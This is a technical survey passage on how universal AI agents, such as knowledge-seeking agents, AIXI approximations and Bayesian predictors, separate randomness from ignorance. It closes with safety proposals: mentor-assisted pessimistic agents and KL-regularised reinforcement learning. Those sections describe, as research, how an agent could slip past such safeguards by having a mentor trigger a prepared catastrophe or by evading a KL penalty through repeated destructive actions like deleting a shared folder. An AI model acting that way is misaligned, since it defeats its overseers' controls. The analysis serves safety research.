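After opening the box once, Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA always prefer the coin. If eight coins were tossed together, neither agent would ever open the box. Shannon-KSA, for example, gets eight bits from every toss and only one from the box. If the fair coin is a single hypothesis, KL-KSA opens the box and then gains nothing from the coin. If its hypotheses are instead recordings, each toss rules out half of them, and KL-KSA values the coin as much as Shannon-KSA does.

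The choice of hypotheses can also make KL-KSA ignore something it could learn. With coin C, it expects 0.531 bits of information from the first toss if its hypotheses are the two biased coins. If its only hypothesis is the combined process, it expects no information, although both sets of hypotheses give the same forecasts. Unlike AIXI, KL-KSA isn't fully defined until its hypotheses and their weights are chosen.

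Noise can become informative, and KL-KSA takes that into account. In Young's example of a hidden bit $J$, a coin toss $Y$ and a sensor that compares them, KL-KSA would have no interest in observing $Y$ before the sensor reports, but would observe it afterwards.

### Learning, noise and traps in theory

In an interview published by Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that his 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments. In others, it may mistake noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that both Shannon-KSA and KL-KSA are strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic computable environments, meaning that the gap to the best possible policy closes with probability one. It also notes that knowledge-seeking agents may fail to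 seek knowledge unless their semimeasures are normalised to correct for missing probability.

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) introduced KL-KSA to handle noise. The paper defines the agent for any countable class of environments and any prior, but concentrates on the class of all stochastic computable environments with a prior based on Solomonoff's. A fair coin is a single short hypothesis in that class. After enough tosses, the hypotheses that specify a fixed sequence of outcomes and still fit the data have little weight, so the agent expects to learn little from tossing the coin again.

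Orseau and colleagues prove that KL-KSA learns the true environment in a strong sense, because it learns to predict the results of actions it does not take. AIXI has no such guarantee, as the cliff example showed.

They also show that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps. In Muehlhauser's interview, Orseau considers whether an agent that aims to predict everything might jump into a trap where every observation is the same. He says that KL-KSA gives such an action no value, because its goal is to gain information and the trap offers none.

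This protects the agent's future information, but not necessarily the agent or anyone else. Suppose a button either does nothing or freezes all percepts forever, with equal probability, and the agent has 100 other bits to learn. If future bits count as much as present ones, pressing the button first yields 1 + ½ × 100 = 51 bits on average, while pressing it last yields 101. The agent therefore leaves the button alone while it has other things to learn. After that, pressing it is the only action that still offers any information.

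BayesExp, an agent proposed by Tor Lattimore, combines the two goals. It normally acts like AIξ, but when KL-KSA's expected gain exceeds a threshold, it seeks information for one effective horizon. Aslanides and colleagues list it, with Thompson sampling, among the agents whose average shortfall in reward goes to zero. In the betting example, whether the shortfall goes to zero again depends on the hypotheses. If the hypotheses are recordings, the agent expects one bit of information from every toss and never stops exploring. All three actions reveal the toss, so the agent has no reason to prefer one, and if it chooses at random, its average reward is (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.53.

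### Experiments in a small maze

Aslanides and colleagues tested these agents in a maze of 10 × 10 tiles. One tile contains a dispenser that gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 whenever the agent is on it. The agent loses 1 for walking and 10 for bumping into a wall. It sees only whether each of the four neighbouring tiles is a wall, so the dispenser looks like any empty tile until it gives a reward. The agents planned six cycles ahead by sampling 600 possible futures, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 runs.

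They used two sets of beliefs. In one, the agent knows the maze and is uncertain only about the location of the dispenser. In the other, it is uncertain about every tile separately. *AIXIjs* (2017), the thesis that accompanies the paper, reports the percentage of reachable tiles that each knowledge-seeking agent had visited after 200 cycles, as a mean with one standard deviation:

| Agent | Only the dispenser's location unknown | Every tile unknown |
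|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.93 |
| Square-KSA | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon-KSA | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

When only the dispenser's location is unknown, an agent that finds the dispenser has nothing left to learn about the maze. KL-KSA then has no preference among its actions and moves at random, whereas Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA stay on the dispenser because its irregular rewards are the only noise left. Some of KL-KSA's lead therefore comes from random movement. Its lead over Square-KSA is 11 points, with a standard error of about 5, which is only moderately strong evidence.

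The differences are clearer when every tile is unknown, but they don't come from noise alone. The value Shannon-KSA assigns to a percept rises without limit as the percept's probability falls. According to *AIXIjs*, this interferes with planning and makes the agent seek ever less likely events, which would explain why it falls behind Square-KSA.

In a test designed to trap the agents, a tile next to the starting position produced random percepts from a large set. Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA stopped exploring and watched it continuously, but KL-KSA explored as usual. This is the most direct demonstration of the effect, although the designers made the noise source more attractive than anything else in the maze.

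The MDL agent failed for a related reason. It considers hypotheses in a fixed order, beginning with the one that puts the dispenser in the corner where the agent starts. Since a real dispenser gives no reward a quarter of the time, a series of cycles without reward never refutes this hypothesis outright. After 200 of them its relative weight would be about $10^{-120}$, yet the agent stayed in the corner for the whole run. With a dispenser that always gives a reward, one cycle without reward rules out a location, and the MDL agent did better than AIξ. It was also lucky, since it searches near its starting point first and the dispenser in that test was at one of the locations it counts as simple.

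Thompson sampling also did poorly, although its class contained the true environment. None of its 50 runs found the dispenser in the first 50 cycles. The sampler picks a possible location, walks there and waits until its planning horizon ends. A real dispenser has only a 0.4% chance of giving no reward for four cycles in a row, so most of the waiting is wasted. Some of the locations it picks are also too far away for its planner to reach. When the researchers gave both agents ten cycles of foresight and 100 milliseconds per action, the gap to AIξ narrowed, because planning with one hypothesis takes less computation than planning with the whole mixture. Asymptotic optimality implies little about performance in the first few hundred cycles.

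Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA earned more reward than AIξ, although AIξ should earn at least as much on average as any other agent with the same beliefs. Both benefit because the only noisy tile is also the only one that gives reward, but that doesn't explain why they beat an agent that seeks reward directly. Increasing the number of samples AIξ uses for planning to 2,000 gave a similar result. The thesis describes a bug in the planner as implausible and leaves the result unexplained. The two publications also disagree about whether AIξ earns more or less when every tile is unknown. The experiments illustrate the theory well, but the exact rankings may depend a good deal on the planner.

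### Curiosity and noisy screens

Practical learning systems had the same problem long before these experiments. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) traces it to the early 1990s, when Jürgen Schmidhuber rewarded agents for prediction errors, expecting errors to be large in places an agent hadn't explored. But errors are also large in front of a noisy television screen, and they stay large however long the agent watches.

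Schmidhuber's own remedy was to reward a decrease in prediction errors instead of the errors themselves. The agent then has no reason to keep watching a fair coin, since it can't get better at predicting it. But it would also lose interest in the pseudorandom generator described earlier. Predictions of the generator's output don't improve for over a thousand bits, so an agent that goes by recent progress would probably leave before the pattern became detectable.

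In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues tried to have an agent predict only the features of the world that it can affect. Yuri Burda and colleagues then gave such an agent a remote control for the television. The noise now depended on the agent's actions, so it counted as something the agent could affect, and the method became vulnerable to it again. Burda's group later developed random network distillation, which avoids predicting what happens next. One network learns to reproduce the output of another, fixed network for each situation the agent encounters, and the agent receives a reward where the copy is still poor. The fixed network always gives the same output for the same input, so the process the copy has to learn involves no randomness.

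Other researchers train several networks and reward the agent where their predictions disagree. This resembles KL-KSA, with the networks as hypotheses. If each network predicts the average outcome, they all learn to predict 0.5 for a coin and the disagreement disappears. If each network instead predicted a particular sequence of tosses, their predictions would disagree forever, like the recordings. Disagreement can also understate ignorance, as it did in Johnson and colleagues' labelling experiment.

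Mavor-Parker and colleagues instead subtract the noise. Their network predicts both the next observation and the variance of that prediction, and the agent's reward for curiosity is

$$r=\frac1D\sum_{j=1}^{D}\bigl((s_j-\hat s_j)^2-\eta\,\hat\sigma_j^2\bigr),$$

where $s_j$ is one of the $D$ components of the observation, $\hat s_j$ is its prediction, $\hat\sigma_j^2$ is the predicted variance, and $\eta$ sets how much the variance counts. For a fair coin with outcomes 0 and 1, a trained network predicts 0.5, so the squared error is always 0.25. The variance is also 0.25, and with $\eta=1$ the reward is zero.

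They first tested this on pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same image of a 0, but a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. A network that only minimized its prediction errors kept assigning much larger rewards to the random pairs, while the network that subtracted the predicted variance learned to reward both kinds equally. In mazes with four or six rooms, the two kinds of agent explored about equally well without a television. When the researchers added one that the agent could switch, only the agent that subtracted the variance explored much of the maze.

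The method depends on an accurate estimate of the noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues would ideally reward epistemic uncertainty directly, but they consider estimating it for complex observations such as images an unsolved problem. The predicted variance is a substitute, and it can include anything the network has failed to learn. The network would probably predict the same high variance for a screen showing pseudorandom output as for real noise, so the agent would ignore a pattern that AIXI could eventually predict.

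## What happens in computable approximations

AIXI's formula over deterministic programs and its formula over stochastic environments agree only when their infinite sums are computed in full. A computer can run only some of the programs for a limited time, so it has to cut the sums short, and the two formulas can then give very different forecasts.

A deterministic program that prints a particular record of 1,000 fair coin tosses almost always needs about 1,000 bits, while the rule "heads with probability one half" might need only ten. There are about $10^{301}$ strings of 1,000 bits, so no practical search will find the long program. If the computer drops every program longer than 100 bits, fewer than $2^{101}$ programs remain, and the chance that any of them prints the 1,000 tosses is below $2^{-899}$. The deterministic sum is then almost certainly zero and gives no forecast, while a sum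 over stochastic environments with the same length limit still gives heads a probability of about 1/2.

The problem remains if Solomonoff's prior is approximated by drawing programs at random according to their weights, a proposal that Veness and colleagues mention. A sampled program that copies its tape has only a $2^{-1000}$ chance of reproducing a given record of 1,000 tosses. The sampler could draw only the header and treat the unread bits as random, but then it would be using a stochastic hypothesis.

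Even with unlimited time, a computer can't converge on AIXI's exact choices. *On the Computability of AIXI* gives two reasons. First, two actions can have exactly the same value, and no program can reliably detect a tie. When AIXI has to guess a fair coin toss, for example, successive estimates of the two values might alternate forever between favoring heads and favoring tails. Second, with an infinite future, the usual definition of value counts only histories in which the agent survives forever. To address these problems, the paper accepts any action whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best and changes the definition of value. A program can then converge on the resulting agent's choices in the limit, but nobody can tell when it has run long enough.

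### AIXItl and the policies that must prove their worth

Hutter first considered limiting the environments in the mixture to those with a program of at most $l$ bits that runs within $t$ steps:

$$\xi^{tl}(e_{1:n}\,\|\,a_{1:n})=\sum_{\rho\,:\,\ell(\rho)\le l,\;t(\rho)\le t}2^{-\ell(\rho)}\rho(e_{1:n}\,\|\,a_{1:n}).$$

This mixture handles noise well because the coin is one short, fast environment in the sum. Planning is the weak point. Hutter shows that the agent would outperform any planner of limited size that searches every possible future by brute force, but points out that such planners play chess very badly.

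AIXItl therefore limits the agent's policies instead of its environments. In every cycle it runs all policies of at most $l$ bits for $t$ steps each. Each policy proposes an action and claims a value for it, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest claim. To stop policies from exaggerating, it admits only those with a proof, of at most $l_P$ bits, that their claims never exceed their true value

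$$V=\sum_q2^{-\ell(q)}(r_k+\dots+r_m).$$

The sum runs over all deterministic programs $q$ that fit the history, including very long ones that contain every past toss. A short policy in a noisy world only needs a proof about the total weight of these programs, so it doesn't have to find or run them.

Suppose a 20-bit header describes the game in which the agent can accept a sure 0.6 or guess a fair toss for a reward of 1. The header copies each toss from the tape. Whatever the first $n$ tosses were, one setting of the literal bits fits them, so the programs with this header that fit the history have a total weight of $2^{-20-n}$. The same short argument covers every history. In the last cycle, a policy that takes the sure reward can claim $0.6\times2^{-20-n}$, and one that bets can claim $0.5\times2^{-20-n}$. The claims halve with every toss because Hutter leaves the weights unnormalised,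 but their order stays the same. A policy only has to count the tosses to compute its claim.

AIXItl's weakness is that it compares proofs as well as policies. If the best available proof for the sure reward established only half of that weight, the claim would drop to $0.3\times2^{-20-n}$ and the agent would bet. Hutter concedes that AIXItl is superior only to policies that justify their actions with high claims, and that a good policy may have no short proof. The agent is also far too slow to build. Each cycle takes about $2^l\cdot t$ steps, which is about $10^{30}$ for $l=100$ even if each policy runs for only one step, and checking the proofs beforehand takes even longer.

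### Charging for running time

A prior can also penalise slow programs without excluding them. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed one such prior, the "speed prior", in 2002 and expected apparent randomness in the world to be pseudorandom. Whether a penalty on running time supports that expectation depends on how heavily the prior penalises program length.

Suppose a program of $\ell$ bits that runs for $s$ steps has weight $2^{-\ell}/s$. With a ten-bit header and about one step per toss, the copying program gives each record of $n$ tosses a weight of $2^{-10-n}/n$. For a million tosses, the weights of all possible records sum to about $2^{-30}$. The pseudorandom generator from the earlier example takes 1,000 bits to describe and has a 128-bit seed, so the weights of its possible outputs sum to $2^{-1000}/s$. This prior therefore gives much more weight to a real coin than to the generator.

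If length counts twice, the weight becomes $2^{-2\ell}/s$. The million-toss records together then weigh about $2^{-1{,}000{,}040}$, and the generator's outputs weigh $2^{-2128}/s$, so even a very slow generator is far more probable than a coin. Under this prior, someone about to see a long patternless record should expect it to be pseudorandom, because the prior penalizes every truly random bit and a generator needs only a few of them.

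The heavier penalty also weakens the guarantee for real coins. With the weight $2^{-\ell}/s$, the prior gives a record at least the fair coin's probability divided by $2^{10}n$. The three-step convergence argument then limits the total squared error over $n$ tosses to $10\ln2+\ln n$, or about 20.7 for a million tosses. Under the heavier penalty, which counts length twice, the same argument allows a squared error of about 0.69 per toss. This bound is useless, because even a forecaster who is always certain has a squared error of only 0.5 per toss on a fair coin. The forecasts may still be good, but the usual proof can't show it. For a deterministic sequence that a short program prints quickly, the bound for both priors grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

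Dividing a program's weight by its running time only slightly delays recognition of the generator. The ideal predictor recognises the generator after about 1,118 bits. If the generator takes a trillion times as many steps as copying, a predictor that weights programs by $2^{-\ell}/s$, where $\ell$ is program length and $s$ is running time, recognises it about 40 bits later. Under a strict time limit that excludes the generator, the predictor would never distinguish its output from noise.

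Hutter discusses the same difference for a message encrypted with RSA, a method whose security depends on how hard it is to find the prime factors of a large number. The public key determines these factors, so AIXI has very little left to learn before it can read the message. No practical amount of preparation would let AIXItl read it. AIXItl's uncertainty about the message comes from a lack of computation rather than from chance, and more observations might not reduce it.

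### Context trees and the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimate

Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent that ordinary computers can run. It replaces AIXI's sum over programs with context tree weighting, which predicts each bit from the bits just before it, and it plans by Monte Carlo sampling of possible futures.

The basic component is an estimate for a coin of unknown bias, due to Krichevsky and Trofimov. After $a$ tails and $b$ heads, it gives heads the probability

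$$\frac{b+\frac12}{a+b+1}.$$

For the run HHTH, the forecasts for heads are 0.5, 0.75, 0.833 and 0.625 before the four tosses, and 0.7 after them. The formula is a Bayesian mixture over all biases from 0 to 1, with a prior that puts more weight on biases near 0 and 1. It gives a particular sequence of 500 heads and 500 tails a probability of about $2^{-1005.3}$, compared with $2^{-1000}$ for a fair coin. Not knowing the bias therefore adds about 5.3 bits of log loss over the 1,000 tosses. The agent only has to store the number of heads and the number of tails.

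A context tree uses many such estimates. Each leaf represents one context, defined by the most recent bits, and keeps separate counts of the bits that followed that context. A tree with no branches keeps one pair of counts for all tosses, while a tree with one branching keeps one pair for tosses that follow heads and another for tosses that follow tails. Trees with more branches have a lower prior weight, which replaces the preference for short programs.

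The agent averages over all trees up to a maximum depth $D$. There are already 458,330 trees of depth five or less, but a recursion avoids listing them. At each node above the maximum depth, it computes

$$P_w=\tfrac12P_{\text{KT}}+\tfrac12P_w^{0}P_w^{1},$$

where $P_{\text{KT}}$ is the probability of the data at that node if the tree stops there, and $P_w^{0}$ and $P_w^{1}$ are the results from the two branches below. At the maximum depth, $P_w$ is simply $P_{\text{KT}}$. Each new bit changes only the nodes along one path, so the work grows in proportion to $D$.

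With a maximum depth of one, there are two trees, each with weight 1/2. Suppose the tosses are HTHTHTH, and the first serves only as context. The tree without branches gives the other six tosses a probability of 0.0049. Every toss after heads is tails and every toss after tails is heads, so the tree with a branch gives them a probability of 0.3125 × 0.3125 = 0.098. The odds are 20 to 1 in favour of the branch, and the combined forecast for tails on the next toss is 0.857. For the run HHTTH, in which each side follows each side once, the odds are 3 to 2 against the branch, because the unnecessary second pair of counts makes the data less probable.

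In the full agent, each bit of a percept has its own tree. The contexts also include the agent's actions, which the trees do not predict.

### Which counts represent chance

Aslanides and colleagues label the weights in a Bayesian mixture "uncertainty" and the probabilities within each environment "noise". Under these labels, some ignorance in MC-AIXI-CTW counts as noise. The weights express uncertainty about which tree is right, but the forecast at a leaf also includes uncertainty about the coin's bias. After HHTH, the leaf forecasts heads with probability 0.7, which has an entropy of 0.881 bits. All of this counts as noise if the hypotheses are trees and the tree is known, but if the hypotheses are biases, 0.754 bits are noise and 0.127 are ignorance.

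Anyone who can read the counts at the leaves can recover the second split. After 350 heads and 150 tails, the forecast is still almost exactly 0.7, but only about 0.001 bits are due to ignorance of the bias. An observer who sees only the forecast can't distinguish the two cases.

Every leaf keeps updating its estimate, so no hypothesis in the mixture has a fixed probability of heads, and the fair coin is therefore missing. Veness and colleagues show that this does little harm in environments where the next percept depends only on a limited stretch of the recent past, by fixed rules. If the trees are deep enough, the total expected squared error grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of cycles, whereas AIXI's total has a finite limit. The average error per cycle therefore still goes to zero.

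The difference is bigger for a pseudorandom generator. Its next bit usually depends on its hidden state in a way that a table of recent bits can't capture with any realistic amount of data. The agent would forecast about 1/2, and its counts would suggest that little ignorance remained, but the counts measure only what is still unknown about each leaf's coin and can't show whether a better kind of model exists.

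### Planning by sampled futures

To choose an action, the agent simulates possible futures. It draws each simulated percept from the whole mixture, rather than committing to a single hypothesis as a Thompson sampler does. It updates the counts as if the percept were real, continues to a fixed horizon, and then restores the old counts. The search tries promising actions more often, but gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. Because simulated percepts change later forecasts, the search can favor actions that give up some reward to gain useful information.

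Sampling adds its own error. If the agent simulated the bet on a fair coin 25 times, the simulated rewards would average more than 0.6 in about 11% of cases, and the bet would look better than the sure reward. The agent can reduce this error by running more simulations, but not by observing more real tosses.

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on several noisy games. In Tiger, one of two doors hides gold, with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, with a reward of −100. Listening has a reward of −1 and correctly indicates the tiger's side with probability 0.85. After one sound, opening the apparently safe door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two sounds that agree, the probability of being right is 0.97, and the expected reward rises to about 6.7. The agent has to allow for noise in each sound while it reduces its ignorance of where the tiger is. Opening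 a door once one side leads by two sounds yields an average of about 1.08 per cycle, and waiting for a lead of three yields about 0.98. The agent averaged 1.12 over a test of 5,000 cycles, which is within the chance variation expected from the better rule.

The table gives the resources the agent needed to play near its best, and its average reward per cycle. The last column shows the result with a simpler planner that samples futures without building a search tree.

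| Game | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Reward | Simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| Biased rock–paper–scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Noughts and crosses, random opponent | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In biased rock–paper–scissors, the opponent always repeats rock after winning with it, and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is to play scissors against the random moves. Those rounds average zero reward, but whenever scissors loses to rock, the opponent repeats rock and paper wins the next round. These guaranteed wins make up a quarter of all rounds, so the best possible average reward is 0.25. The agent achieved this average by learning to exploit the opponent's one predictable move.

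Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, took far more experience to learn. The opponent's random strategy limits the average profit to 1/18 per round, which is hard to detect among much larger wins and losses.

These results are good evidence that the context trees can learn and use noisy rules, and the agent did at least as well as two competing algorithms on every game that allowed a comparison. They are weaker evidence about whether the agent explores well, because Veness and colleagues forced it to take random actions during learning, at rates they chose separately for each game. Planning far enough ahead to explore in the ideal Bayesian way would have taken too much computation.

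### Neural networks trained to imitate universal prediction

A neural network can learn to imitate a Bayesian mixture without listing the hypotheses. During training, a computer draws an environment from the prior, generates a sequence from it, and adjusts the network to give each next symbol a higher probability. A network that minimises the average logarithmic loss makes the same forecasts as the mixture. Trained on many examples of coin C, it would give heads a probability of 0.5 at first and 0.82 after one head. Its parameters stay fixed after training, so it learns about the current coin only from the tosses in its input.

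*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to sequences from a universal Turing machine, with limits on program length and running time. Larger networks did better, and large Transformers also transferred what they had learned to other tasks. Large networks reached optimal performance on variable-order Markov sources. Grau-Moya and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks can represent the mixtures over programs that Solomonoff's method needs.

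That inference is weak, because context trees describe variable-order Markov sources, and context tree weighting predicts these sources well without using programs. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues more generally that low prediction loss doesn't show that a network weights programs by $2^{-\ell}$. Coin tosses are an especially poor test, because the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimate predicts them nearly as well as the universal prior does. The two would perform differently on a long pseudorandom sequence.

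Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, analyze a network that is only nearly optimal. Let $\eta$ be its excess loss in bits, averaged over sequences from the mixture. They prove that its extra squared error, averaged over environments according to the prior, is at most $\eta\ln2$. However, in a single environment with prior weight $w$, the extra error can be of order $\eta/w$.

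The proof constructs a network that predicts a deterministic sequence as if it were a series of fair coin flips. The sequence has an opening with probability $2^{-20}$ under the mixture, and the proof replaces the next 10,485 forecasts after that opening with 1/2. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss, but the opening is so rare under the mixture that the average loss rises by no more than 0.01 bits. In the environment that produces the sequence, the squared error is 0.5 on each of those symbols, or about 5,240 in total. If that environment's prior weight is close to $2^{-20}$, the ideal mixture's total squared error would be at most about 14.

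AI tools drafted the proofs in this new preprint, and Li and Teng say they checked them. The example's arithmetic is easy to verify by hand, but the example describes a possible failure, not one observed in a trained network. Li and Teng also show how to reduce the risk. If a fixed share of the training data comes from a rare but important family of environments, the guarantee for that family's average error depends on that share, not on how rare the family originally was. Li and Teng say that a 2026 follow-up by Genewein, Grau-Moya and others, *Algorithmic compression via pretrained neural networks*, leaves imperfect training as an important open problem.

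### What the outputs reveal about ignorance

The pair test of Johnson and colleagues also works on a network's own forecasts, by adding an imagined toss to the input and seeing how the next forecast changes. After an imagined head, an accurate network's forecast for another head rises from 0.5 to 0.82 for coin C but stays at 0.5 for coin A. The test also works for a context tree when the counts are hidden. An imagined head raises the forecast from 0.7 to 0.75 after HHTH, but by less than 0.001 after 350 heads and 150 tails.

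Longer imagined sequences can show how much of the uncertainty would go away with more tosses. They don't show which hypotheses, if any, the network uses, and they can miss ignorance that takes a long time to resolve, as with the pseudorandom generator.

The method also assumes that the network's forecasts are accurate. In Li and Teng's construction, the network assigns the next symbol a probability of 1/2 more than 10,000 times in a row, as it would for a fair coin, even though a short program may determine every symbol. Imagined tosses can't correct this mistake, because the network would evaluate them using the same faulty forecasts.

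## Safety arguments that depend on the difference

In several proposals for safe AI, an agent asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Whether the agent ever stops asking depends on how it measures uncertainty and which hypotheses it uses.

### When to ask for help

Suppose an agent may consult a person before each bet on a fair coin. It doesn't know the coin is fair, and it starts by considering every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, its forecast is still 1/2, so the next toss still has an entropy of one bit. But the part of that entropy due to ignorance of the bias has fallen from 0.279 bits to about 0.007. If the agent asks whenever its total uncertainty exceeds 0.9 bits, it will keep asking forever, but if it asks whenever its ignorance exceeds 0.01 bits, it will stop after about 70 tosses.

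The second trigger works only with suitable hypotheses. As with coin C, the same forecasts can come from biased coins, from recordings of the tosses or from a single process that combines all the biases:

| Hypotheses | Ignorance before any toss | Ignorance after 100 tosses | Behaviour with a trigger at 0.01 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All biases from 0 to 1 | 0.279 bits | 0.007 bits | Stops asking after about 70 tosses |
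| Recordings of the tosses | 1 bit | 1 bit | Always asks |
| One combined process | 0 | 0 | Never asks |

The agent with recordings wastes the person's time, but the agent with the combined process makes the more dangerous mistake, because it doesn't ask even before the first toss, when someone who knew the coin could tell it a lot.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes some rules that other researchers have tested for when an agent that imitates a person should ask that person what to do. One agent asks when it expects to make a large error. If the person sometimes chooses at random, that error can stay large, as it can with a noisy television. Another agent asks when the members of an ensemble disagree, which comes closer to measuring ignorance.

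### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that treats randomness and ignorance differently when it plans. The agent averages over random outcomes within each hypothesis, but assumes the worst about which hypothesis is true.

In every cycle the agent ranks its hypotheses about the world by their current weights and keeps them, from the top down, until they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of the total. With weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02 and $\beta=0.95$, it keeps the first three. If $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set it keeps, it follows the policy

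$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta}V_\nu^\pi.$$

A plan worth 0.9 under the first two hypotheses and 0.1 under the third therefore counts as 0.1, and the agent prefers a plan worth 0.5 under all three.

Such an agent would avoid anything unfamiliar, so it might never learn which unfamiliar things are safe. Cohen and Hutter therefore add a mentor, a person or trusted policy that can choose an action in the agent's place. To decide whether to ask the mentor to act, the agent draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor, as in Thompson sampling. It computes the value $X$ that the mentor would achieve if both hypotheses were true, and compares it with the worst-case value $Y$ of its own best policy. The agent asks the mentor if $X$ exceeds $Y$ by more than a random positive amount $Z$, or if $Y$ is zero.

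Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability one, the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, while the probability of asking goes to zero. Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Let $E$ be any event that a program can detect within certain limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

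$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true environment.

The constant $c_E$ comes from the proof, which constructs a twin of the true environment. The twin behaves exactly like the true environment until $E$ happens, then gives a reward of 0 forever, as AIXI's formula does after death. Until then, the two make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays at its initial value, $c_E$. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent keeps the twin among its hypotheses. Then any plan that immediately causes $E$ has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor.

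The designers don't have to describe $E$, or even think of it, but the agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. Suppose the true environment has a prior weight of 0.01 and its twin takes ten more bits to describe, so $c_E$ is about 1/1,024. For a 99% guarantee, $1-\beta$ can be at most about $10^{-7}$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true environment gains weight before the agent takes over. If this raised its weight to 0.5, $1-\beta$ could rise to about $5\times10^{-6}$.

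The theorem doesn't apply to events that the mentor completes. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails ½. They prove that the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever the value of $\beta$. An observer will then eventually become 99% sure that the choices don't come from a fair coin, which would probably never happen if the mentor made them all. For a very pessimistic agent, this is compatible with the safety theorem only if the mentor usually makes the choice that finally convinces the observer. An agent could similarly prepare a catastrophe that an unsuspecting mentor then sets off.

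### Why the pessimist needs stochastic hypotheses

All these results assume that the true environment is in the agent's class. Cohen and Hutter allow stochastic environments, and in the safety theorem their programs can read an endless supply of random bits, as the program that copies its tape does.

A bet on a fair coin shows the problem with a class that contains only recordings. Suppose a correct guess earns a reward of 1, a wrong guess earns 0.1, and the agent can take a certain 0.4 instead. The agent considers only the next reward and knows that its mentor always bets on heads. If its only hypothesis is the fair coin, both $X$ and $Y$ are 0.55, so it bets and never asks the mentor.

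If the hypotheses are recordings that are evenly divided on the next toss and $\beta$ is at least ½, the agent takes the sure 0.4, like the worst-case agent in the earlier betting example. When it decides whether to ask, it has a ½ chance of drawing a recording that shows heads, in which case $X$ is 1. If $Z$ is uniform between 0 and 2, as in an example from Cohen and Hutter, the agent asks with probability ½ × 0.3 = 0.15, however many tosses it has seen. Its own policy earns 0.4 per cycle, while the mentor earns 0.55 on average. Both performance guarantees fail because the agent treats the coin's randomness as ignorance and assumes the worst about it.

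Even with the right class, the guarantees are of little practical use yet. Cohen and Hutter have no tractable algorithm for large classes, and their performance results hold only in the limit. They also report that extreme pessimism did more harm than good in an earlier experiment with worst-case planning. Their agent is less extreme, since it averages over chance and ignores the least plausible hypotheses, but it still treats beneficial new events with as much suspicion as disasters.

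### Staying close to a prediction of a person

Another way to keep an agent safe is to make it behave roughly as a trusted person would. Developers of language models commonly begin with a model that predicts human text, then train it further by reinforcement learning and penalize it for moving too far from the original predictor. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell, 2024) argues that this constraint becomes unreliable when the predictor is Bayesian and the agent is very capable.

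A small probability can reflect either randomness or ignorance. Suppose a predictor gives a probability of 0.01 that a person will delete a shared folder. The person might do this at random, one time in a hundred, or the predictor might assign 99% probability to the person never doing it and 1% to their always doing it. Both cases give the same forecast for the first occasion, but the probability of ten deletions in a row is $10^{-20}$ in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

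The usual penalty is the relative entropy from the convergence proof, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL). Here it is the average of $\ln(\pi/\xi)$, where $\pi$ and $\xi$ are the probabilities that the agent's policy and the predictor give to the agent's actions. It is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. If the agent deletes the folder ten times, the penalty is 46 nats when the predictor's uncertainty about deletions represents chance, but only 4.6 when it represents ignorance. For a thousand deletions, the penalties are 4,605 and 4.6 nats. The second penalty doesn't grow because, after the first deletion, a predictor that treats the agent's actions as the person's assigns probability 1 to the person always deleting the folder.

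Training the predictor on more data from the person can make the KL of the person from the predictor small, but it doesn't directly limit the KL of the agent from the person. If the person never deletes the folder and the predictor gives deletion a probability of 0.01, the KL of the person from the predictor is only about 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the predictor exactly has a KL of zero from it, but an infinite KL from the person, because it sometimes deletes the folder.

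The theorem of Cohen and colleagues extends the example to an ideal predictor that uses Solomonoff's prior. For each model $\nu$ of the person, the class contains a second model $\nu'$ that acts like $\nu$ until some event $E$ happens, and then switches to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. If $E$ has never happened before, the two models have always made the same predictions, so the person's past behaviour can't count against $\nu'$. Its weight is smaller than that of $\nu$ only because it has a longer description, which takes at most

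$$\Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi(h))+d$$

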